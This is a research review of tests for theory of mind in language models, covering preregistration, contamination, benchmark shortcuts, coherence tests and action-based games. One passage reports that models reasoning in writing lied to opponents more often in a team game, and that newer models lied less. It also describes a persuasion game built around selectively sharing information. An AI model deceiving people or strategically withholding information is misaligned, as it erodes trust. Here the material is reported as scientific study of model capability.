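| Result that would count against the claim | A 95% confidence interval that lies entirely below ten percentage points |

The exact version matters because a company can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. The unit of analysis matters because the 600 runs in this example are not equivalent to 600 participants. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that replies from one model are not independent observations.

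Exclusion rules can reverse a study's conclusion. In the 2022 study by Trott and colleagues, GPT-3 did better than people before the preregistered exclusions and worse after them. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the data could have decided whether GPT-3 or people came out ahead.

Robustness checks need to be preregistered too, since a researcher can run many and report only the ones that worked. Vaccaro considers results from three models chosen in advance much stronger evidence than three successes picked from six models.

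The last row is the easiest to leave out. Gilestro asked sceptics to name in advance a result that would change their minds, and it is fair to ask the same of people who claim to have found theory of mind. Otherwise they can blame any failure on a bad prompt.

### How common is it?

In psychology, preregistration is now fairly routine. The Open Science Framework, a free public registry, had passed 100,000 registrations by 2022. Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is consistent with preregistration reducing p-hacking, although researchers who preregister may also test different kinds of hypotheses.

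Research on language models is further behind, and Vaccaro calls its norms for disclosing such choices underdeveloped. Trott and colleagues' 2022 study shows that preregistration is practical for theory-of-mind tests. In a later study of poker-playing agents, the researchers say they specified their analyses in advance. It is hard to say how common preregistration is, partly because the field has no central record of it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests a public registry of all preregistered analyses that use language models.

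Readers also cannot fully verify some preregistrations. For *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of a longevity-tuned language model, the researchers froze their plan in a private repository and published its hash, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file. A reader who gets a copy of the plan can check it against the hash, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody outside the team can confirm when it was written. Depositing the plan in a public registry would have solved this.

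A plan is also of little use if nobody compares it with the finished paper. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for making this comparison in a structured way. It also explains that pasting both documents into a chatbot is a poor substitute because the outcome depends on how the user words the request, which brings analytic flexibility into the check itself.

### Cheap pilots and short-lived models

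The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration necessary, because expense no longer discourages researchers from searching for a version that works. Horton and colleagues have a point, since anybody can cheaply rerun such an experiment with other prompts. But published code reproduces only the version the researcher chose, and few reviewers will have time to explore the rest.

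Pilot runs are a harder problem because they are easy to hide. Collecting data from toddlers takes months, so it is difficult to run the whole study secretly before registering it. With a language model, a researcher could run everything, register the successful version and then claim to have collected the data afterwards, all within a few days. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried, and to attest that data collection has not begun. This still relies on honesty, but lying in a public record is riskier than leaving something out of a paper.

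Thomas and colleagues propose a remedy that depends less on honesty and takes advantage of the rapid turnover of models. Researchers develop their method on current models, then register it along with rules for which future models are eligible. They run the real test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model doesn't exist yet when they register, they can't tune their prompts on it. In the period Thomas and colleagues studied, a researcher who registered on a random day would have had a median wait of about ten days.

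They tried this on two tasks where they knew there was no effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day did not tend to be lower. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings, some deliberately slanted, on 20 models. They counted a p-hack as successful if a model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. In each task, about 73% of successful hacks failed on the next model. In the preregistered part of the study, six of seven failed.

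These figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the "hacks" in the diary task were probably luck. Tossing a coin for each of 100 diary pairs would give 53 or more "second day" answers about 31% of the time. In the diary task, 44 of 184 usable results (24%) reached the cut-off. Combinations that reached it on one model reached it on the next 27% of the time, hardly more than average. Testing on a new model usefully filters out lucky results, but the diary task provides little evidence about whether the method stops a prompt that really does bias the answers. The review task is more informative, because its successful combinations carried over to the next model more often than average (26% against 12%).

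Waiting for the next model works well for testing whether language models in general track beliefs, but it doesn't test whether GPT-4 does, because GPT-4's successor may be more capable or may have trained on the test materials.

### Held-out stories and registered reports

To test a claim about one particular model, researchers can keep the model and change the stories. Machine-learning researchers routinely hold out test items, keeping them unused until they have finished developing a system. Someone testing for theory of mind could write 100 stories, use 40 to develop the prompts and scoring, register the analysis, and only then run the other 60. It would be better still if another team wrote the 60 and released them after the registration, so the researcher could not try them beforehand. If the results influence the next version of the prompt, the researcher needs new stories to test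 that version.

Preregistration leaves room for unexpected findings, which answers much of the worry that it stifles discovery. Many interesting agent behaviours will first appear in runs where nobody was looking for them, and researchers should report them. They only have to label such a finding as exploratory and confirm it with new data before treating its p-value as a real test. If the design has to depend on early results, they can register it in stages. Vaccaro gives the example of a rule that if pilot accuracy is above 90%, the researchers will switch to a harder set of questions they have already written.

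In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees in principle to publish the paper whatever the result. This removes much of the incentive to p-hack, and it keeps null results from going unpublished, which preregistration alone doesn't do. Reviewers can also catch a design flaw, such as practice films that always put the object on the same side, while there is still time to fix it.

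Registered reports can take longer than planned, as ManyBabies 2 did. The team expected to submit the finished paper a year after the journal accepted the plan, but pandemic closures, incompatible eye-trackers and slow data processing delayed it. A language-model study avoids most of those problems, but the model might be withdrawn while reviewers are still reading the plan. Researchers could use an open-weight model, which they can store and run indefinitely, or register a rule for choosing a replacement.

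## Which controls separate tracking a mind from using a shortcut?

Kulke and colleagues edited a film to check whether an actress's movements, rather than her beliefs, guided where people looked. Controls for language models follow the same logic. A researcher thinks of a shortcut that would produce the right answers, then writes items on which that shortcut and belief-tracking give different answers. Each control tests only the shortcut it was written for, so a model that passes may still be using a different shortcut.

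### Memorised answers

A model may have seen the test and its answers during training. This problem, called contamination, is hard to detect from outside. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) checked for it using SocialIQa, a collection of questions about social situations with a public test set and a secret one. A model that had memorised the public answers should do worse on the secret questions. They drew 11 samples of 100 questions from each set and found no significant difference in performance for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They called the result inconclusive, which seems right, since samples of this size could easily miss a gap of two or three percentage points.

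When a developer publishes a model's training data, researchers can search it for the test passages. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, reused 192 passages that Trott and colleagues put online before the OLMo 2 models were trained. They searched the 437,000 most relevant post-training examples for OLMo 2, and three million for its successor OLMo 3, and found no exact copies. They also looked up the dataset's known web addresses in the index of Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of the text used before post-training. The crawler had visited some of those pages but had not saved the passages.

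This is much better evidence than anyone outside OpenAI can get about GPT-4. But the search would have missed paraphrases and copies at unknown addresses, and it can't rule out that a model has learned the general form of a Sally-Anne story from other examples.

### The word "thinks"

Trott and colleagues found that models favour the original location more when a passage ends with "thinks" than when it ends with "goes to get". Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models on the same passages and took the more probable location as the answer. "Thinks" made models more accurate when the character had a false belief and less accurate when the belief was true. Larger models did better on the false-belief passages but worse on the true-belief ones.

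The results for OLMo 2 are easier to interpret as the percentage of passages in which the model picked the object's original location. A model that tracked beliefs perfectly would pick that location in 100% of passages where the character missed the move and 0% of passages where the character saw it.

| OLMo 2 size (parameters) | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", saw it | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw it |
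|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 23 | 29 | 25 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 0 | 56 | 31 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 10 | 94 | 81 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 25 | 98 | 65 |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model answers 94% of false-belief passages correctly by picking the original location, but it also picks that location 81% of the time when the character watched the move. What the character saw therefore changes its answers by only 13 percentage points, compared with 44 points with "goes to get". So "thinks" gives a higher false-belief score than "goes to get" but weaker evidence of belief-tracking, which a researcher who tested only false-belief passages would miss.

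Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that models learn this from people's habit of writing "thinks" when somebody may be wrong. Someone who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally write that Alex *knows* Bo went there.

To test whether the verb causes the shift, they changed the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They took pairs of passages that differed only in the last sentence and subtracted the activity for "goes to get" from the activity for "thinks". The result was a list of numbers, which they called a think vector. They could add this vector to the model's activity, or subtract it, while the model processed another passage. They built each scenario's vector from the other 11 scenarios so that it could not carry details of the story being tested.

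Adding the vector to "goes to get" passages raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true beliefs. Subtracting it did the opposite. This is good evidence that the difference between the two endings causes the shift in this model, but weaker evidence about the word "thinks" in particular, because the endings also differ in whether they describe a belief or an action. The researchers acknowledge that they should repeat the analysis with verbs such as "believe" and "assume".

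With both endings, the two largest OLMo 2 models still respond to what the character saw, so they have some sensitivity to knowledge as well as the habit. A simple control is to count a passage as correct only if the model gets it right with both endings, and to report results for true and false beliefs separately.

### Habits that pass the standard stories

A model could also pass by assuming that characters in such stories are always mistaken. Shapira and colleagues looked for habits like this by testing 15 models on six tasks. They compared each score with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. When the answers are unbalanced, this is a better comparison than random guessing. One Google model got 96% on questions about triangles and circles that move like people, where the baseline was 52%. On a task about what can be inferred when someone "knows" or "thinks" something, GPT-4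 got 43%, below the baseline of 63%.

Each story in the faux pas task has four questions. GPT-4 answered all four correctly for 27% of stories, below the baseline of 30%, but it answered 74% of individual questions correctly, above the baseline of 55%. If its errors were independent, 74% accuracy per question would give 0.74⁴, or about 30%, for whole stories, so the low story score adds little to what the question score already shows.

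Their most informative test applied Ullman's alterations to all of Kosinski's stories instead of just two. On the stories in which an object moves, GPT-4 got 97.5% of the original false-belief questions right, and 83.3% when somebody told the character about the move. It got none right when the containers were transparent, or when the object was on a container instead of in it. An older model, text-davinci-002, got 66.7% right with transparent containers and 71.4% with the object on a container.

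GPT-4 had improved on the standard story but got worse on versions where the character can see the truth, as one would expect if it had learned the standard story's pattern more thoroughly. It did well when somebody informed the character, which was also one of Kosinski's controls, but failed when the character only had to look. This explains how it could solve 75% of Kosinski's tasks and still fail here. The percentages are rough because this part of the test had only 73 questions spread over several kinds of change.

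Ordinary adults fail some theory-of-mind tasks, so Shapira and colleagues are too strict when they conclude that a model that fails even one lacks the ability in general. They more reasonably require that a result hold when the format of the question changes. For example, GPT-4's score on SocialIQa fell from 79% to 72% when they told it to reason step by step before choosing an answer.

Newer models may be less fragile. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with other models, on established tests and newly altered prompts, and concluded that reasoning makes models more robust on these tasks. Kouwenhoven and colleagues had found that reasoning training made the effect of "thinks" stronger, but they scored the probability of the next word, so the models could not write out their reasoning first.

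### Stories that follow a template

Hand-written alterations are slow to produce and cover only the cases somebody thought of. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) automated the process with a system called ExploreToM. They programmed a set of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling somebody something in private, and how each one changes what everyone believes. If Beth salts an apple while Anne is out of the room, the program records that Anne doesn't know the apple is salted. It can also add a secret observer, or a person too distracted by a phone to notice. Because the program tracks every belief, it can work out the right answers without a language model.

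The system then searches for stories that the tested model gets wrong. It builds each story a few actions at a time, and gives every partial story *s* a cost:

*f(s) = g(s) + h(s)*

Here *g(s)* is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and *h(s)* is a small penalty if the story seems unlikely to meet requirements such as having exactly three people. The search extends the stories with the lowest combined score, so it moves towards those on which the model is least accurate.

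GPT-4o's accuracy fell as low as 9%, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell as low as 0%. A person checked 100 of the questions and agreed with the program's answer key on 99% of them, so errors in the key do not explain the low scores.

But 9% is GPT-4o's worst result across 18 kinds of story, and it scored 77% on its best kind. The search also selects stories because GPT-4o fails on them, which biases its score downward. Stories selected because a different model fails on them give a fairer estimate. In a random sample of questions, GPT-4o got 61% right on stories selected for its own failures, 68% on those selected for Llama's, and 74% on those selected for Mixtral's.

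It is also unclear how much these failures reflect an inability to track beliefs. On some questions, every character would give the same answer, so a model can answer by tracking the facts alone. GPT-4o got only 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions on which characters' beliefs differed. Sclar and colleagues reply that nobody can track beliefs about the world without tracking the world. They are right, but this means a model could fail ExploreToM mainly because it loses track of who moved what.

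There do not seem to be published ExploreToM scores for the newest models, but other tests give some idea of where they stand:

- *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), in a version updated to include GPT-5.4, used generated stories of 100 events and added matched questions that don't involve mental states. Every model did far worse on the theory-of-mind questions than on the matched ones, and the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 on the former differed by only 9%.
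- *Jev-ToM* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on BigToM, a set of short stories that a language model wrote from causal templates. It got 65.0% of the belief questions right and 96.2% of the control questions. GPT-3.5 did about as well, with 68.2% and 97.3%.
- A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied the names, colours and objects in a short false-belief story and had models estimate where the character would look. GPT-5 put almost 100% on the right container every time, while GPT-4o's estimates were erratic.

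So newer models handle short, standard stories very well, but there is less sign of progress on long ones. Oddly, on BigToM, GPT-5.6 Luna got 92% of questions right when it had to apply a mental state, for example to predict an action, but only 65% when asked about the beliefs themselves. All the better models show the same gap, so the belief questions may be flawed.

### Benchmarks with a built-in shortcut

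New stories don't help if the same simple rule answers all of them. In June 2026, Zhong, Lai and colleagues audited eight popular theory-of-mind benchmarks for such rules in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. They became suspicious when a model they had trained on one benchmark, Hi-ToM, did better on harder questions (over 95% right with three or four nested beliefs) than on easier ones (89.5% with one or two).

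The audit has two parts. First, a language model reads sample questions and proposes shortcuts, such as "choose the first location mentioned". The audit then runs each shortcut as a program on other questions from the benchmark. A shortcut counts as plausible if it beats both guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points (p < 0.05). Second, the audit measures how well surface features, such as an answer's length or the words it shares with the story, predict the correct answer.

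Four of the eight benchmarks failed the audit: Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM. On Hi-ToM, one rule gets about 95% of all questions right, and 99% of those with three or four nested beliefs. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* puts chance level at 6.7%, since each question has 15 options. To answer where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, the rule is to find where the beans were when Nathan left the room and ignore Emma and Jack.

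If the question were only where Nathan thinks the beans are, the rule would usually give the right answer for the right reason, because he would usually think they are where he last saw them. So a high score on Hi-ToM may be fair evidence that a model tracks what one person has seen, but it is very poor evidence that the model tracks beliefs about beliefs.

A benchmark may also have a shortcut that a particular model doesn't use. On the four flagged benchmarks, the shortcuts scored over ten percentage points higher than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o cannot have been applying them consistently. To find out how it was answering, researchers would need questions on which the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

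Shortcuts matter more when developers train on a benchmark, because training rewards whatever produces the right answer. Zhong and colleagues trained two small models on ExploreToM and then tested them on Hi-ToM:

| | ExploreToM before | ExploreToM after | Hi-ToM before | Hi-ToM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 49.5% | 93–96% | 38.5% | 31–33% |
| 7 billion parameters | 62.0% | 94–96% | 43.6% | 34–35% |

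The models became nearly perfect on the benchmark they had trained on and worse on the other one. In contrast, Sclar and colleagues had raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's Hi-ToM score from 30% to 59% by training it on ExploreToM stories. The two teams used different models and training set-ups, which may explain the conflict. But if following a rule is enough to score 95% on Hi-ToM, changes in its scores are not good evidence about theory of mind.

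Zhong and colleagues then trained models on the four benchmarks that passed the audit. They did not repair the flawed benchmarks, so the comparison is between different tests rather than flawed and corrected versions of the same test. On OpenToM, a set of narrative stories, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 46% to 83% when trained on correct answers alone, and to 89% when rewarded for correct answers it reached by writing out its reasoning. The larger model clearly outperformed the smaller one, which it had not done on ExploreToM. They also report that models trained this way with written reasoning improved on benchmarks they had not trained on.

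This improvement on other benchmarks is the most useful result, because a rule that fits only one benchmark shouldn't help with another. Still, a benchmark can pass the audit if it contains a shortcut that nobody has found. The researchers estimate that language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts.

### Two stories with the same logic

Most of these controls look for a particular shortcut. Muchovej and colleagues, a team at Yale University, instead started from what a theory of mind should be able to do. They treat it as a model of how mental states cause behaviour, and set three requirements:

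1. *Coherence.* It combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict actions.
2. *Abstractness.* It works in the same way when the setting changes.
3. *Consistency.* Its predictions of actions from mental states fit its inferences of mental states from actions.

To test coherence, the researchers invented a setting called ContainerWorld. Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. The researchers tested all 243 versions, combining nine possible sets of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents. Since Jason acts on his beliefs, the actual contents should not affect the prediction.

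If Jason acts sensibly, he opens the box, which is nearer, unless he believes that it holds only fruit he dislikes and that the basket holds something he likes. That exception applies in four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so a rule that always predicts the nearer container would be right about 85% of the time. The researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with this rule, other rules that left out beliefs or desires, and a full model of human reasoning. The predictions agreed best with the full model, which is evidence that they are coherent.

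They then translated every version into a second setting, MovieWorld. Jason is at a foreign film festival where he doesn't speak the language. One film starts in five minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so he can see only one. Each is an action film, a romance or both. The logic is the same as in the first setting, with waiting in place of walking and film genres in place of fruit. If GPT-4o were using one abstract model of behaviour, its answers in one setting should closely predict its answers in the other.

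| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jason's action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| His beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| His desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| His beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well. GPT-4o's predictions in MovieWorld still agreed best with the full model of human reasoning, but less closely than before.

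The correlation of 0.48 may be less bad than it sounds. If GPT-4o gave all-or-nothing answers and picked the easier option 85% of the time in both settings, a correlation of 0.48 would mean that its answers matched in about 87% of cases, compared with about 75% if they were unrelated. The paper gives no figure for people, whose answers might not correlate perfectly either. A person might reasonably walk 50 steps for an orange but refuse to wait an hour and a half for a romance. The correlation of 0.18 for desires is harder to explain away because it is close to zero.

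The researchers tested consistency within one setting at a time. They applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own action predictions to calculate what it *should* infer about Jason's mind from each action. Its actual inferences did not match. Because a model might not reason in a Bayesian way, they also tried an easier test, in which they gave GPT-4o each mental state it had inferred and checked whether it predicted the action it had just explained. Suppose Jason chooses the later film, believing it is a romance, and a model infers that he likes action films. That inference is strange but consistent if the model also predicts that an action fan with those beliefs would choose the later film. In both settings, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect score the researchers expected.

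This is some of the best evidence that a model can give human-like answers without having a unified theory of mind, because it doesn't depend on trick questions or on matching human opinion. But it comes from a single model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, tested in November 2024. The researchers expected other models to do no better, but accepted that future ones might. The result can't be treated as a finding about the models of late 2026 until someone repeats the test on them.

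### Are altered stories a fair test?

Ullman's alterations inspired many of these controls, but he also co-wrote an objection to them. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, warn that as test-writers make items harder for models, the items also demand more memory, physical reasoning or attention to unusual wording. A model that fails may lack one of those abilities rather than theory of mind.

One of their examples is a story altered by Shapira and colleagues. A hard drive contains audio files, but "confusingly" its label says "video files". An engineer's boss tells her that the drive contains audio and that she should ignore the label. She then reads the label. The correct answer is that she still believes the drive contains audio. But "confusingly" suggests that somebody will be confused, and readers normally assume that a writer mentions the label for a reason. Developers train models to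 treat what users write as relevant, which may make the models more likely to answer wrongly.

The reason a model fails a test may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use it as a counsellor, and Hu and colleagues accept that such a person may want the harshest test available. But the reason matters a great deal for the claim that a model does not track beliefs. In ExploreToM, for example, models also scored low on purely factual questions, so their failures on belief questions may have another cause.

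Altered items can also make a model look better than it is. If a company sees a published failure, or finds the test items in its users' messages, it can train its next version on those items. The new version can then pass them even if it handles others no better. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". They recommend open models that stay fixed, because training away is difficult to rule out for commercial models that change without notice. Researchers who test a commercial model should assume that a secret set of stories is no longer secret once they have used it.

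Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on altered stories than on the originals, though still much better than the models. Researchers therefore can't assume that people would score 100%. In a fair control, people answer both the original and the altered stories in the same written form that the model receives, and researchers set the rules for excluding inattentive participants in advance. They should compare the model with people's average accuracy, not with a majority vote.

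The important measure is therefore how much more the alteration lowers the model's accuracy than people's. If people drop from 95% to 85% and a model drops from 95% to 60%, the model loses 25 percentage points more. Factual questions about the same stories can help explain the difference. If the model doesn't recognize that popcorn is visible through clear plastic, it has misunderstood the physical situation. If it recognizes this but still answers that Sam, who is looking at the bag, believes it holds chocolate, the problem is much more likely to be with beliefs.

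However, human answers should not define what counts as correct, because people who know where an object is tend to let that knowledge affect their estimate of where an uninformed character will look. GPT-5 showed no such bias in the study from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*. This result counts in favour of the claim that GPT-5 tracks beliefs, but against the claim that it does so the way people do.

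## What do tests that require action show?

In most tests of theory of mind, the model reads a story and answers a question about what a character believes or will do. A question such as "Where will Sally look?" is itself a hint that Sally's view matters. An agent at work gets no such hint. It has to notice that a colleague's belief bears on the task, work out what the belief is, and decide whether doing something about it is worthwhile. A model that works out the belief correctly whenever it is asked could still fail to notice that the belief matters, or misjudge whether to act.

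The computation that produces a language model's answer may not also guide its actions. Researchers rarely worry about this with people, because someone who says that Sally will look in the basket would also wait by the basket to surprise her. Several teams have therefore tested models in games, from rock-paper-scissors to poker, where the score depends on what the model does.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

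*Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this difference the "knowing-doing gap".

The main experiment is very simple. A model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measure regret, which is how far the model falls short of the best possible player:

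*regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)*

Here *r\*ₜ* is the best player's reward in round *t* and *rₜ* is the model's. Regret per round is 0 for perfect play and about 1 for random play. The researchers also had each model predict the opponent's next move, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had played the winning reply to its own prediction.

| | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had used its predictions | Actual regret per round |
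|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played hardly better than at random. Mixing rock, paper and scissors evenly is the safest strategy against an opponent who might exploit a pattern, but it makes no sense against one who has just played rock fifty times. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason at length, predicted poorly but played very well, though its regret rose to 0.91 against opponents that reacted to its moves.

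So good prediction doesn't guarantee good play, or the reverse. It is less clear that the experiment tests theory of mind, because the learning program only keeps a table of past moves and rewards, yet it did about as well as the best model. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what it achieves, not by how it works. Failures are also hard to interpret. When the researchers told Llama 3 70B what the opponent's next move would be, its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the learning program. If a model often fails to play paper after being told that the opponent will play rock, a lack of theory of mind isn't the reason.

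### Ask, tell or pass

A better test would make the right action depend on what somebody knows. The text game in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) does this. The model is player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. The players are in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. They move objects around and sometimes leave. A player outside the room learns who enters and leaves but not what happens to the objects.

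At the end of each scenario, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the player answers, the model can ask a player what is in a container, tell a player what is in one, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point, and passing deducts nothing.

In one scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag. If the model chooses to pass, B will answer "apple", having last seen one there, and the team will get nothing. The model should tell B about the ball, because the team then gets one point, minus half a point for telling.

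Now suppose that nobody touches the bag after B leaves. B will answer correctly without help, so the model earns a full point for passing but only half a point for telling. A model that tells B everything, even what B already knows, therefore loses points.

The scenarios test four components:

| Component | Who must answer | When to pass | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | The model | The model stayed in the room | The model left and others stayed: ask B |
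| Teammate's knowledge | B | B stayed in the room | B left and the contents changed: tell B |
| True or false belief | B | B left, but B's belief is correct | B left and the contents changed: tell B |
| Teammate or opponent | Any of them | An opponent must answer (a lie also counts as correct if the model knows the contents) | B needs or has the information: tell or ask B |

Ackerman ran each of the 26 scenarios ten times, with different objects and containers, on 28 models released since May 2024. A model that always picks the same one of the two plausible moves scores 50% on each component. The game was probably new to the models. Six of twelve distinctive phrases from its text never appeared in public training collections totalling about 4.6 trillion tokens.

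The results depend heavily on whether a model can write out its reasoning before it moves. Ackerman reports that without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 were at chance on every component. The most recent models matched people at modelling others, but no model did notably better than chance at modelling its own knowledge. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all four components, and several also matched people at modelling their own knowledge. The newest models tested were from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series, so the study doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026.

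The statement about older models is too sweeping. Ackerman gives detailed scores for seven of the more capable models, including these five:

| Without written reasoning | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge | True or false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 90.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 76.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 91.7% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0% | 98.3% | 60.0% |
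| GPT-5.2-chat | 50.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are both older than GPT-5, and both were well above chance on the teammate's knowledge.

But a high score on that component is weak evidence of belief-tracking, because an agent can get full marks by telling B whenever B is outside the room and passing otherwise. On the true-or-false component, B is outside in every scenario, so an agent following this rule would always tell B and score 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.3% and 60.0%, close to what the rule would produce. GPT-5.2-chat was the only one of the seven models to do well on both components. So fewer recent models show evidence of tracking others' beliefs without written reasoning than the scores for the teammate's knowledge suggest.

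The comparison with people is rough. Ackerman recruited ten participants through Slack channels about AI alignment, and each saw every scenario once. Ackerman suspects they were brighter and more attentive than average, and uses their results only to show that the scenarios are clear and the game is playable.

### Where the answer gets lost

Two control experiments help explain why models that pass the Sally-Anne test do badly here. In one, Ackerman kept the stories but replaced the choice of move with a question, such as what B believes is in the bag. When B's belief was false, six of the more capable models answered correctly 99.7% of the time on average. In the other, Ackerman kept the rules and points but replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The average score on true or false beliefs rose from 64.3% to 97.4%.

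So these models can report what B believes, and they can choose the right move when given B's belief. They often fail when they must do both at once without written reasoning. Written reasoning helps because the model usually goes through what each player saw, which gives it much the same list. In one scenario, B watches C put an orange in the bag and then leaves. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. With written reasoning, it noted that B had seen the orange, and it passed.

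The list barely helped the seven weakest models still available, whose average score on true or false beliefs rose from 42.9% to 50.2%. They played badly even with the beliefs spelled out, so their failures in the original game provide little evidence about whether they track beliefs.

### Extra events and extra changes of belief

Ackerman also made the scenarios harder in two ways. Some had more events, but no more changes in what anybody knew or believed. Others had more changes of belief, and Ackerman compared them with scenarios of the same length that had fewer. For example, while B is away, D might take the apple out of the bag, making B's belief false, and later put it back, making the belief true again.

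When models did not write out their reasoning, extra irrelevant events had small and inconsistent effects. Extra changes of belief lowered the scores of models that had otherwise done well at modelling others.

This is what one would expect from a model that tracks what B believes and whether that belief is still true. Each relevant event requires an update, which can fail. If each update succeeds 95% of the time, the model gets 95% of stories with one update right, but only about 86% of stories with three. Irrelevant events require no update. If the problem were simply the length of the story, irrelevant events would have lowered accuracy too.

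Ackerman calls this suggestive evidence of tracking, which seems about right, because a shortcut could also produce the result. A model that follows the rule "tell B if anybody touched the container while B was away" would ignore irrelevant events and get the simple stories right, but fail when the apple goes back into the bag. Looking only at stories in which B's belief changes several times and ends up false could separate the two explanations. A model following the rule would get all of these stories right, whereas a model that tracks beliefs but occasionally makes mistakes in updating them should do worse than on simple stories.

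### Not knowing that one doesn't know

The failures in scenarios about the model's own knowledge are the most surprising result, but the points system makes them hard to interpret. In a typical scenario, C puts an apple in the box and the model leaves while the others stay. The model will have to name what is in the box, and the answer key requires it to ask B. GPT-5 asked B when it used written reasoning, but chose to pass instead when it did not.

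Asking guarantees half a point if B tells the truth. Passing earns a full point if the apple is still there and nothing if it isn't. So passing is better on average if the apple is more than 50% likely to still be there. No further moves appear in the story, but under the rules a player outside would not hear of them. A player who thinks there is a 70% chance that the apple is still in the box should pass, despite knowing that they don't know where it is.

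In a control that avoids this problem, Ackerman asked the models directly whether they knew for certain what the container held, with no points at stake. Six capable models averaged 61.5%, compared with 95.0% for the same question about B, so they really were worse at recognising their own ignorance than B's.

That may still be partly due to a convention of storytelling. Readers normally assume that if a narrator doesn't mention an event, it didn't happen. In one failed attempt, DeepSeek-R1 concluded that a brick must still be in the basket because the scenario described no change. But people playing the game overcame this assumption, and so did several models once they could write out their reasoning.

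Models that wrote out their reasoning also lied more to opponents. If an opponent, C, correctly believes that the bag holds an apple, a model that tells C it holds a brick loses half a point but may deny the other team a whole one. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman thinks this may be because of how developers now train the models' character. A low score for deception could therefore reflect a trained reluctance to lie rather than an inability to see that a lie would work.

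### Persuading someone whose mind is hidden

Outside such games, an agent often has to find out what someone believes by talking to them. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a persuasion game called MindGames. The persuader wants a target to choose proposal A out of three. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects. The target knows five and at first prefers another proposal, such as C.

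The target is a program that always chooses the proposal that best fits its values, given what it knows. It will choose A if it learns two particular facts, but B if it learns everything, so a persuader who shares all the information loses. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask, and the target answers truthfully but volunteers nothing.

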